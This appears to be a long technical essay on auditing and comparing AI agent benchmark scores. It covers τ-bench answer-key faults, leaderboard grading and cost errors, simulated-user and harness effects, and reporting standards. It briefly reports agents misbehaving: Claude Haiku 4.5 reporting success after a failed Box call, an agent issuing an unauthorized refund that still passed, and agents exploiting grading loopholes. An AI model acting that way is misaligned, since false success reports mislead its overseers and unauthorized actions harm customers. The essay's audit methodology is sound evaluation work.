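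If both pages cover the same agents and runs, the agent that scored 83.1% passed about 21.6 of the 26 clean tasks per run and at most 7.8 of the 24 dropped tasks. This low pass rate fits the diagnosis that many of the dropped tasks mark correct work as wrong, though they may also be harder. At least some of them can be passed, because an agent that passed only the clean tasks could score no more than 52% on the full set, and at least one agent scored higher.

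Dropping a task is quick and doesn't require anyone to decide what the right outcome is, but the remaining 26 tasks give a less precise score and may leave out whole kinds of request. Repairing the answer key keeps those requests in the benchmark, provided the new key is right.

Sierra chose to repair faulty tasks for τ³-bench, released in March 2026. Many of the corrections came from Amazon's audit and others from outside contributors, including several from Anthropic. Sierra reports more than 75 fixes on its repository page. Some remove wrong actions from the answer keys, and others add instructions for what the simulated user should do when its first choice is unavailable. A wiki article on τ-bench gives Sierra's breakdown as 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. When Sierra reran several models, their airline scores rose by roughly 14 to 20 points, while retail changes ranged from a small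 drop to a gain of about 5.5 points.

Model developers have more reason to report answer keys that wrongly fail their own agents than keys that pass bad work. According to the wiki article, Sierra's fixes also closed loopholes that had let agents reach the goal state in unintended ways. Benchmark maintainers have to look for such loopholes themselves.

Faults on this scale also occur in benchmarks other than τ-bench. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1. The largest gain in score among the agents they reran was 12.1%.

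### How to audit the tasks

An auditor can start with checks that need little reading and use the results to choose which tasks to read closely.

| Check | Sign of a fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the reference solution on a fresh database | It returns an error or fails | Missing record, changed tool or faulty setup |
| Grade an agent that does nothing, and a deliberately spoiled solution | Either one passes | The grader checks too little |
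| Compare the key with the policy and records by script | An exchange for the same item, or a card the customer doesn't have | Wrong key |
| List the tasks that all strong agents fail | The agents reach the same end state | Wrong key or impossible task |
| Split each failure into database and message checks | Only the message check fails | Wrong required string |
| Compare repeated runs by one agent | Two or more defensible end states | Ambiguous instruction |
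| Read a random sample, including passes | A pass that broke the policy | Loophole |

A replay can also fail because of the auditor's own installation. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solutions for 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks failed the tasks' own tests in the researchers' environment. Another 10 produced no verdict, and one environment didn't build. The researchers treated these as setup failures and excluded the tasks. Without this check, an evaluator would have blamed the agents for setup failures on up to half of the tasks.

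The do-nothing agent will also pass some sound tasks. In the τ²-bench version that *Veritas* covers, the reference solutions for 24 airline tasks leave the database unchanged. The auditor has to read those tasks to check whether the agent should refuse the request or only answer a question.

Reading only suspicious tasks finds faults efficiently but does not measure how common they are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, acknowledges this limitation. Its auditors checked only questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, so the overall error rate remains unknown.

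Reviewing a random sample of tasks gives an estimate of how many in a benchmark are faulty. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed 200 randomly chosen tasks from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. It found faults in 68, or 34%, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 41% for the whole set. The BIRD team's November 2025 update had left 47 of the 68 unchanged, so a recent round of corrections is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of faults.

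Two people can read every task in a benchmark the size of τ-bench. For a larger one, I would read all the tasks that the mechanical checks flag and a random sample of the rest, then publish the sample's error rate with its confidence interval. Readers can then use that rate in the ceiling formula.

### Episodes that the software never graded

Even when the tasks are correct, scores are wrong if the evaluation software mishandles the episodes. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) checked two public leaderboards, HAL and the one for τ²-bench, using only their published files, without running an agent. It found four errors, each of which produced a plausible number without stopping the software.

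The first error affected a comparison of two agent harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, a harness for this benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's harness for many kinds of work. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are much worse at customer service.

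The gap came from how the Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench's software grades an episode only if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated user sends the stop marker. The Generalist usually sent one closing message and exited before the user had sent the marker. The software then recorded a zero without comparing the databases. It graded 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

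Liu replayed the agents' recorded tool calls and graded the missing episodes by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the overall gap. The results for individual models still varied:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
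| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Each Generalist figure is based on only 40 to 82 episodes, so the small differences in the table don't show which harness is better. Grading every episode had a clearer effect on the leaderboard overall, reversing 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among the 27 archived runs with the two harnesses.

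Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no write, where the rule passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a write, its score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In 23 of those episodes, the agent had made the correct change but received a zero.

Dividing the published score by the graded share gives 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59, which is well above the true 0.43 because the ungraded episodes succeeded less often than the graded ones. Correcting the score requires grading every episode. Liu also recommends publishing the graded share beside each score, since a reader who saw 0.30 next to "51% graded" would know something was wrong.

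### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL also reports the cost of each run, and for many runs this figure was twice the real amount. Its logging software recorded a model call twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's client, and the program that computed the cost added the identical token counts from both records. Liu found exactly doubled token counts in 70 of 134 runs and correct counts in 46.

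The doubling of recorded costs depended on the harness and the model's provider, so it affected only some agents and distorted comparisons between agents on HAL's charts of accuracy against cost. The stored *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning at $149.98, but the run cost $74.99. Both prices are plausible for 50 tasks, but the software can catch the error by adding up only the outermost record of each call and printing the ratio of the original total to this new one. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means double counting.

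The third error put the grader's actions into the agent's record. To build the goal state, τ-bench's grader resets the database and replays the reference actions. It does this in the same environment object that the agent used, and that object adds every executed action to one list. HAL then saved the whole list as the actions taken by the agent. Liu found grader actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the list contained the complete reference solution.

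The grades were unaffected, but the saved records include the grader's actions, so anyone who counts the agents' actions or trains a model on these records is partly using the answer key. Replaying a record can reveal the problem. Among records whose reference solution contains at least two ordinary actions, replaying the saved list reproduced the recorded grade in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, this rose to 92%.

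Removing the grader's actions from the records afterwards is difficult. They usually come at the end, so Liu's first audit checked only the end of each episode and missed 73 Generalist episodes with grader actions in the middle. When each action occurs, the software should record whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader made it. It could also run the grader in a separate environment.

Liu reported the three errors to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026. They reproduced all three and added notices to the site, dated 5 October. According to the notices, some cost rows count responses twice, the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, and users of the logs should remove the reference actions. The maintainers left the old scores, costs and records unchanged, and anyone who downloaded the files earlier will not see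 the notices. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the archive.

### Regrading old episodes

When a benchmark's grading changes, its maintainers can apply the new rules to saved episodes instead of paying for new runs. τ²-bench has a command for this. Liu tested it with four versions of the software and found that regrading can change scores for both good and bad reasons.

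Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of the banking tasks, with a warning that older banking scores were not comparable with new ones. In the result files that Liu could regrade, no pass became a fail. Even so, regrading reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among the 17 submissions on the leaderboard and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Sierra published the scores from before and after regrading.

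Release 1.0.0 substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its changelog listed the task fixes but included no warning that scores were no longer comparable with earlier ones. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older episodes from four result files, 77 grades changed, some up and some down. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

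Those changes look very different from the gains of 14 to 20 points in Sierra's new runs. The models differ, but another reason is probably that a saved conversation follows the old instruction, while the new key may assume the corrected one. If the simulated user never said which card to use, the agent could not have known which one the new key would require. Regrading is safe when only the grading code has changed. If the instructions, tools or data have changed too, the agents should attempt the tasks again.

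The fourth error was in the regrading command. In solo mode, a telecom setting, the agent has all the tools itself. The command checks for only one of the two agent names that indicate this mode in a file. For four files with the other name, it rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. Every replayed action on the phone then returned "not found", and the software printed warnings and continued. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with the largest drop from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score.

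The signs of this fault were a sudden collapse and a replay full of tool errors. Liu recommends that the software stop if too many tool results differ from those in the saved episode. An outside contributor proposed such a threshold for τ²-bench and a fix for the name check, but Sierra had accepted neither by early November 2026.

Leaderboard maintainers should record the exact version of the grading code and task data behind every score so that later regrading can be traced. When they regrade, they should publish which tasks changed as well as the new totals.

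### What the logs reveal

People found all four errors by comparing scores with lower-level records. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine logs in every agent evaluation. They define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs over a benchmark run. A log should include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision. Otherwise, a zero for a failed task looks the same as a zero for an episode that was never graded.

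Logs can also reveal faults that the final score doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's reasoning may show an unsafe intention before the agent acts on it. HAL's log analysis found test tasks among one harness's demonstrations, and HAL withdrew that harness's results.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators begin by stating what they want to find out. Its worked example uses logs from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, to check whether the evaluation ran as intended. For a stateful benchmark, evaluators can start by asking how each episode ended, and count each agent's transfers, stop markers, step limits, timeouts and crashes. If one agent has many more episodes without a proper ending than the others, those episodes are worth reading first.

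After that, a few passes and failures from every agent are worth reading, including the tool results. Someone who reads only failures will miss an agent that issued a refund without permission and passed.

### Versions of τ-bench and comparable scores

Sierra gave the name τ³-bench to version 1.0.0 of software that is still called tau2-bench, so version 2.0.0 of tau2-bench is newer than τ³-bench. Barres, who helped design τ²-bench, lists the release dates of τ²-bench and τ³-bench on a personal news page.

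| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | June 2024 | Original retail and airline tasks | Historical scores only |
| τ²-bench (software 0.x) | 10 June 2025 | Telecom added, many old faults remain | New baseline for telecom |
| τ³-bench (1.0.0) | 18 March 2026 | More than 75 fixes, with banking and voice added | Breaks comparison with older airline and retail scores |
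| 1.0.1 | 2026 | Banking grading corrected | Older banking scores need regrading |
| 2.0.0 | By November 2026 | Results kept on a separate leaderboard tab | Not comparable with 1.x |

Airline and retail scores from before version 1.0.0 should not be compared with later ones to show progress, because the corrections alone could account for a rise of 15 points. A score on Amazon's τ-Bench Verified or Princeton's 26-task subset is comparable only with other scores on the same set.

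Telecom scores from before and after 1.0.0 may not be comparable. Sierra's announcement mentions fixes to the telecom tasks, but its repository page lists fixes only for airline, retail and banking. Comparing the task files would show whether the telecom tasks changed.

Banking scores can be compared only if they come from the same tasks and the same version of the grader. Barres reported in May 2026 that the best banking score had risen from 25.5% to 37.4% since March. That rise measures progress only if the same version of the grader produced both scores. Scores from other implementations may not be comparable with those on the official leaderboard. Inspect Evals warns that its banking scores are not directly comparable, because its agents search the bank's documents with different tools.

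Version numbers could make this easier. Terminal-Bench now raises the first number whenever a change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires rerunning agents, as it did for version 4.0. The τ²-bench update from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 changed the order of the banking leaderboard, although its version number makes it look like a minor repair.

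## Comparing results on one benchmark when the setups differ

Two teams can run the same tasks with the same grading code and still test their agents under different conditions. One team's simulated customer may volunteer details that the other team's withholds. One team may require its agent to call tools directly, while the other lets its agent write a program that calls them in a loop. Choices like these can change a score by more than the gap between the leading models, and many help some models more than others.

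### The simulated user

NAVER Cloud's technical report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) gives τ²-bench scores for three agents, with two different models playing the customer.

| Agent | Telecom, GPT-4.1 as user | Telecom, GPT-5.1 as user | Retail, GPT-4.1 as user | Retail, GPT-5.1 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 65.1% | 92.3% | 71.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
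| Qwen3 235B | 20.5% | 24.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% |

On telecom, HyperCLOVA trails GPT-5.1 by 16 points with the older simulated user and leads it by 11 with the newer one. HyperCLOVA's own score rises by 27 points with the newer user. That is about five times the standard error for two single runs of 114 tasks, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A more plausible explanation is that the telecom customer has to operate the phone, so an agent whose instructions the older user often carried out badly gains most from a better user. On retail, the newer user lowers two agents' scores by about 4.5 points and raises the third's by 7. No fixed correction could therefore convert scores from one user to the other.

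In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 τ²-bench tasks, with seven models taking turns as the user. GPT-5.5's average over the four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Half of that range is due to one user, GPT-5.4-mini, since the lowest average with any other user was 72.0%. On retail, the agent passed 59% of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because each task ran only once per user, chance could explain much of the 12-point spread among the other six users on the 50 airline tasks, but probably not their 17-point spread on the 114 retail tasks.

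The effect also appears with older models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o agent's retail score differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each user followed its own instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria per task from the user's private instructions and graded the conversations against them. The most common fault was telling the agent things too early. Users in τ²-bench are instructed to wait until the agent asks for information, but one telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." This spares the agent the work of identifying the caller.

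Early disclosure lowered the pass rate by only about 4 points on average, and in many cases the pass rate was higher with it. But it did change what the agent had to do, since in successful episodes the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user disclosed too much. In 24% of successful episodes, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions. A benchmark builder therefore can't choose a user model by looking at agents' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on telecom with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of the conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%.

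These percentages depend on criteria that a single model both wrote and applied, and one author checked only a small sample. The agent's scores don't have this weakness because they come from the benchmark's own grader.

An open-weight user model has an advantage for a benchmark meant to last, because the builder can keep a copy even after a provider withdraws its hosted models. Gemma 31B, an open-weight model, followed all its instructions in 84.5% of conversations, at under 2 cents per conversation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86.4%, at about 5.6 cents per conversation.

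### Expert and non-expert customers

The same model can also play different kinds of customer. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) defines two reusable personas, an expert who gives clear and complete information and a non-expert who gives it gradually. It combines each persona with the same instructions for 21 airline tasks, 25 retail tasks and 37 ToolSandbox tasks. GPT-4.1 played both customers and judged which of a task's subgoals the agent had achieved.

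On the airline tasks, gpt-5 achieved 80% of subgoals over 20 attempts with the expert persona and 77% with the non-expert. Mistral-nemo, a small model, fell from 67% to 36%. Gpt-4o-mini achieved 53% with both personas, so it ranked below mistral-nemo with the expert and above it with the non-expert. A benchmark whose users all write like experts would therefore have ranked mistral-nemo too high for a business with ordinary customers.

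An expert customer isn't always easier to serve. Chong and colleagues found airline conversations in which the expert gave all the information in the first message and the agent then began to invent details. They also found that the persona had less effect when a stronger model played the customer. With gpt-5 as the customer, a gpt-4.1 agent achieved about the same share of subgoals with both personas, apparently because gpt-5 still behaved much like an expert when told to act as a novice. Readers therefore need to know both the persona and the user model to interpret a result. These models are old, the tasks are few and a language model did the grading, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that an expert can be harder to serve.

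Real customers differ from both personas. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. Using the same simulated user makes two agents' scores comparable, but those scores may not predict how the agents perform with people.

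### The agent harness

An agent harness controls what the model sees and when it stops, and the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5 in several harnesses on 454 tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, ServiceNow's benchmark of office work. All the runs below gave the model the same full set of tools.

| Harness around GPT-5 | How it works | Tasks passed | Tokens used |
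|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One agent alternates reasoning and tool calls | 30.2% | 75.8 million |
| AutoGen | Several agents share the work | 30.8% | 63.7 million |
| DeLM | Several agents share the work and a memory | 20.3% | 179.1 million |
| MemToolAgent | One agent draws on stored experience of tool use | 38.6% | 148.0 million |

The scores span 18 points with the same model. MemToolAgent led, but it had built up its memory on practice tasks from the same environments, while the ReAct agent started with no experience of them. The two scores therefore measure different things, and a leaderboard that listed both as "GPT-5" would mislead its readers.

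A harness can also suit one model better than another. Amazon's SABER helped Qwen3 far more than GPT-5 on the corrected airline tasks. Part of the score difference between two harnesses can come from episodes that the software never graded, as happened on Princeton's leaderboard. An evaluator should rule that out first.

### Tool descriptions

An agent has to know what its tools do, and benchmarks differ in how much they tell it. Pysklo and colleagues measured the effect in Agent-Diff, whose tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. They gave nine models all 224 tasks in three conditions, with three attempts in each:

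- no documentation, only the service's name, its address and general instructions (about 400 tokens)
- the documentation of the service that the task uses (3,200 to 10,000 tokens)
- the documentation of all four services (about 22,300 tokens)

Giving agents the relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points, and giving them the documentation for all four services raised it by 6.8. The partial-credit score rose by only 2.4 points with the relevant documentation and 0.2 with all of it, and neither gain was statistically clear. That score counts every assertion equally, so tasks with many assertions dominate it. Pysklo and colleagues infer that documentation helps agents finish simple tasks but helps less with complex ones.

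Much of the benefit of documentation came on tasks that used functions the models had probably never seen. In July 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended, Box introduced an interface for "hubs", which are shared collections of files. The relevant documentation raised scores by an average of 19 points on the hub tasks and 3.4 points on the other Box tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral, the two leaders, gained about 31 points on the hub tasks and nothing on the rest. In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older Box feature called collections, got empty responses, and reported success anyway. With documentation, it created the hub and added the files.

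A benchmark that gives the agent no documentation partly tests what the model learned about the product in training. That is reasonable for Slack, which is in every model's training data, but less so for a company's internal software, where an agent will always depend on the descriptions it is given.

Irrelevant documentation can lower scores. On Linear, adding the manuals for all four services lowered the average by 4 points, while adding only Linear's own manual made little difference.

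Documentation also changed the order of the models. Without it, Kimi K2 ranked fourth with a score of 75.4, just ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast at 74.9. Adding the measured effects of the relevant documentation raises Grok to 79.5 and lowers Kimi to 72.8, which puts Kimi behind both Grok and Gemini 3 Flash.

### The number of tools

EvoHarnessBench mainly tests what happens when a company keeps adding tools. Ke and colleagues ranked the tools by how many tasks need them and released them in three to six stages, starting with the most widely needed. Each task enters at the first stage where all its tools are available. At every later stage, the agent attempts it again with the same model and the same request but a longer list of tools.

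The paper reports that as the tool suite grew, agents began to fail some tasks they could do before, with an average drop of 12.1% on earlier tasks. Everything the agents needed was still available, so the extra tools must have made the right ones harder to find or use.

A second comparison seems to show the opposite. When Ke and colleagues gave a GPT-5 agent only the tools that each task's annotations listed as necessary, it passed 26.0% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks. With the full suite, it passed 30.2% but used nearly three times as many tokens. The two results are compatible, because the first comparison is between an early suite and a later one, while the second is between the minimum set of tools and the full suite. The minimum set has no extra tools for checking a result or looking something up another way, so an agent may do best with a suite somewhere between the two.

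In ServiceNow's experiment, adding up to 15 unneeded tools barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, so small additions probably matter little. But a benchmark that filters the tools for each task is a different test from one that always shows several hundred, even if the tasks are identical.

### Code execution

Tencent's E-Bench has two versions with the same tasks, data and grading, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the agent write code. In the ordinary version, the agent calls the product's tools directly. In E-Bench-Code, it can also write Python programs that call the same tools, so one program can page through a list, filter it and update every match. The agent can't access the database directly in either version.

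Zheng and colleagues ran 11 models three times on each of the 323 tasks in both versions:

| Model | Average, tools only | Average, with code | Gain in points | Cost per task, tools only | Cost per task, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 3.8 | $0.63 | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 5.2 | $1.79 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% | 12.3 | $3.40 | $0.83 |
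| Grok-4.5 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.3% | 61.0% | 8.7 | $0.26 | $0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50.9% | 61.9% | 11.0 | $0.24 | $0.14 |
| Hy3 | 50.2% | 64.4% | 14.3 | $0.05 | $0.03 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 47.9% | 53.0% | 5.1 | $0.45 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% | 19.9 | $0.45 | $0.19 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.1% | 46.9% | 5.8 | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% | 13.2 | $0.03 | $0.02 |

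With code, every model scored higher and cost less to run, but the gains ranged from 3 to 20 points. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from third to first, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from ninth to sixth, and GLM-5.2 fell from fifth to eighth. Kimi-K3 led Opus by 5 points without code and trailed it by 3.5 points with code. Both gaps are small for 323 tasks, but the 8.5-point swing is stronger evidence that code helps Opus more than it helps Kimi-K3.

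On average, the models issued 60.4 tool calls per task without code and 15.9 with it, and the number of turns fell from 14.9 to 9.9. The tool-call count excludes calls made inside a program, so the agents may have read just as many records. They saved tokens because the intermediate results no longer passed through the conversation.

Code helped most with tasks that require filtering by several conditions (10.6 points), collecting a complete set of records (10.1) and counting or ranking (9.5). It helped least with exact judgements about thresholds and limits (7.6). In the task where a player tidies a friend list, a loop can apply the same conditions to every friend, but the agent still has to work out which way the "star" field points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that code reduces the computation agents have to do more than the reasoning. The evidence for this is modest, because the largest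 and smallest gains differ by only 3 points and most tasks belong to several categories.

Zheng and colleagues report that the best pass^3 rises from 58.8% to 68.7% with code, but they seem to have left 39 of the 323 tasks out of the pass^3 figures with code. Nine of those eleven figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 284 but not out of 323. Their averages cover all 323 tasks. Their cost table lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 59.1% with code, which matches its score on a 265-task subset elsewhere in the paper, so the right figure for the whole set is probably 62.5%.

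### Limits and reasoning effort

Evaluations differ widely in when they stop an agent. The original τ-bench allows 30 actions, Chong and colleagues allowed 15 conversational turns on τ²-bench, and NAVER Cloud allowed 200. Agent-Diff stops an agent after 40 turns or eight minutes, and Pysklo and colleagues count an episode as failed if it overflows the model's context. How much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on how fast the provider serves the model that day.

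None of these experiments varied the limit, but figures from E-Bench show which models a tight limit would hurt. On the 265-task subset, Kimi-K3 and Grok-4.5 both made about 60 tool calls per task without code. Kimi-K3 needed 13 turns because it issued several calls at once, while Grok-4.5 needed 30. A cap of 25 turns would therefore cut off many of Grok-4.5's episodes and few of Kimi-K3's, while a cap of 80 tool calls would affect both about equally. With code, Grok-4.5 needed only 10 turns, so the 25-turn cap could affect its results without code but not with it.

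The effect of a turn limit also depends on the user. In the persona experiment, gpt-4.1 made roughly half as much progress per turn on the airline tasks with the non-expert persona. Some of the drop in scores with that persona may therefore come from the 15-turn cap.

The effect of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is harder to estimate because none of these studies changed it alone. Zheng and colleagues ran every model at its highest setting, while NAVER Cloud ran GPT-5.1 at medium, so its comparison with HyperCLOVA does not show GPT-5.1's best performance. Software can also drop the setting without warning. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user without extended thinking because their program did not forward that option to the provider. An evaluator can catch this by checking how many reasoning tokens the provider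 billed.

### A common setup or each model's best

To find out whether one model is better than another, a researcher should change only the model. If every model is tested with the same user, harness, tools and limits, any difference in scores must come from the models or from chance. This is also the right comparison for a company that wants to replace the model in its existing harness.

Even when all models are tested with the same setup, the choice of setup can change which one ranks first. In Tencent's results, Kimi-K3 did better than Opus 4.8 when code was not allowed, but worse when it was. NAVER Cloud ran two telecom tests, each with the same setup for all three agents, and a different agent came first in each. Running a second setup, with another user model or with code allowed, shows whether a ranking holds more widely.

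A buyer who can choose the whole system cares more about each model's score in its best setup. This buyer learns little from a test that forbids code to a model that works best with it. But best-setup scores also favor models whose setups were tuned longest, and a developer may have tuned the harness on the benchmark's own tasks. The scores should also be reported with the cost per task. With code, Opus 4.8 costs more than four times as much per task as Kimi-K3 and scores 3.5 points higher. Some companies would pay the difference to avoid a wrong booking, and others would have a person check the doubtful cases.

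The common setup is the better default for a public leaderboard because outsiders can repeat it with the next model. Results from developers' own setups belong in a separate list that gives their costs and says whether the harness was tuned on similar tasks.

### What a published score should state

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tasks and grading | Version and exact copy of the software, any local changes, tasks left out, share of episodes graded |
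| Simulated user | Exact model, instructions and persona, temperature, reasoning setting |
| Agent harness | Name and version, full prompt, whether the agent can issue several calls at once, any memory from practice tasks |
| Tools | Which tools the agent sees on each task, and the full text of their descriptions |
| Code | Whether the agent can run code, and what that code can reach |
| Limits | Maximum turns, calls, tokens and time, and the share of episodes that hit each limit |
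| Agent model | Exact version, temperature, reasoning effort |
| Runs and cost | Runs per task, results for each task, tokens and price per task |

Jain and Sandhu's appendix fits most of this into a paragraph. It lists the release and exact revision of τ²-bench, two local patches, the temperature of the simulated users, the reasoning setting of each model, and the one simulated user that should have run with thinking but did not. A reader who gets a different score with the same agent can check these settings one by one.

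## Comparing agents across benchmarks with different tools

Benchmarks differ in the tools they offer, the number of written rules, the time they allow and the outcomes that earn credit, so an agent that scores 70% on two of them has not necessarily done equally well on both.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs many benchmarks side by side. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the settings for each, including τ²-bench's telecom tasks and two tests of office work, AutomationBench and AA-Briefcase. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, has tasks that span simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built, agents produce the reports and spreadsheets for a business project that lasts several weeks. The table also includes the original τ-bench airline tasks for comparison.

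| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Limit | What earns credit | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 13 functions and a conversation | 30 actions | Matching database and required strings | 38% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Functions and a conversation with a customer who operates a phone | 100 steps | A working phone | 0% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Web interfaces that it has to find first | 50 turns | Share of objectives completed, or zero after a violation | 0% |
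| AA-Briefcase | Shell commands and code, offline | 500 turns | A rating based on checks and on comparisons with other agents' work | Not a percentage |

Artificial Analysis divides the checks for each AutomationBench-AA task into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but scores zero because it completes no objectives.

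The strictness of the grading can affect scores as much as the tasks do. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% when unfinished tasks earned partial credit, but completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of tasks. Grok 4.6 came second with partial credit, at 66.7%, while Claude Fable 5.1 came second under the stricter measure, at 32.1%.

### One protocol for six benchmarks

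Before anyone can compare agents across benchmarks, each agent has to be able to run on all of them. Most benchmarks assume that a person will write prompts and connecting code for each new agent, and an agent may do badly because that code is poor. Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *General Agent Evaluation*, replaced this work with a common protocol that describes every benchmark in three parts:

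- the task, or what the agent should do
- the context, or what it should know
- the actions it may take

In τ-bench's shop, for example, the task would be to serve the customer, the context would be the retail policy, and the actions would be the 15 tools and a way to send messages. Exgentic, the team's evaluation software, then offers the actions in the form each agent already uses, such as tool calls, MCP tools or Python functions.

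The team tested five agents. Claude Code and OpenAI Solo use Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software, and Smolagent acts by writing Python. The other two are a simple ReAct agent and a variant that first shortlists relevant tools. Each agent ran with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, making 90 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. A later version added two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

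The six benchmarks are τ²-bench's three domains (airline, retail and telecom), AppWorld, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and BrowseComp+ (web research). If the average counts all six equally, τ²-bench makes up half of it, so an agent that handles simulated customers well has an advantage. Only the τ²-bench domains and AppWorld test an agent's changes to the records of a simulated product or business.

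The results appear on the Open Agent Leaderboard, which listed these five combinations at the top:

| Agent | Model | Average success | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with shortlist | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct with shortlist | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

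Newer models have replaced all of these, but the differences between agents are still informative. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average varied by 11 points across four agents, and the cost varied by more than a factor of two. With the same ReAct agent, Opus and Gemini had equal success rates, but Opus cost almost six times as much.

Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so a company that budgets from the cost of a successful run will spend more than it expects, especially if its agent often fails.

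Bandel and colleagues found that the choice of model accounted for 85 times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent. They also found that changing the agent could move a single model's result by up to 11 points. These findings seem to conflict, but an invented example shows how both can hold:

| | Model A | Model B | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 73% | 50% | 61.5% |
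| Agent Q | 62% | 61% | 61.5% |
| Model's average | 67.5% | 55.5% | |

Here, agent P scores 11 points higher than agent Q with model A and 11 points lower with model B. The two agents therefore have the same average, and an analysis of the averages would show no variance due to the agent. A company that has already chosen its model should compare agents with that model and ignore the overall ratio.

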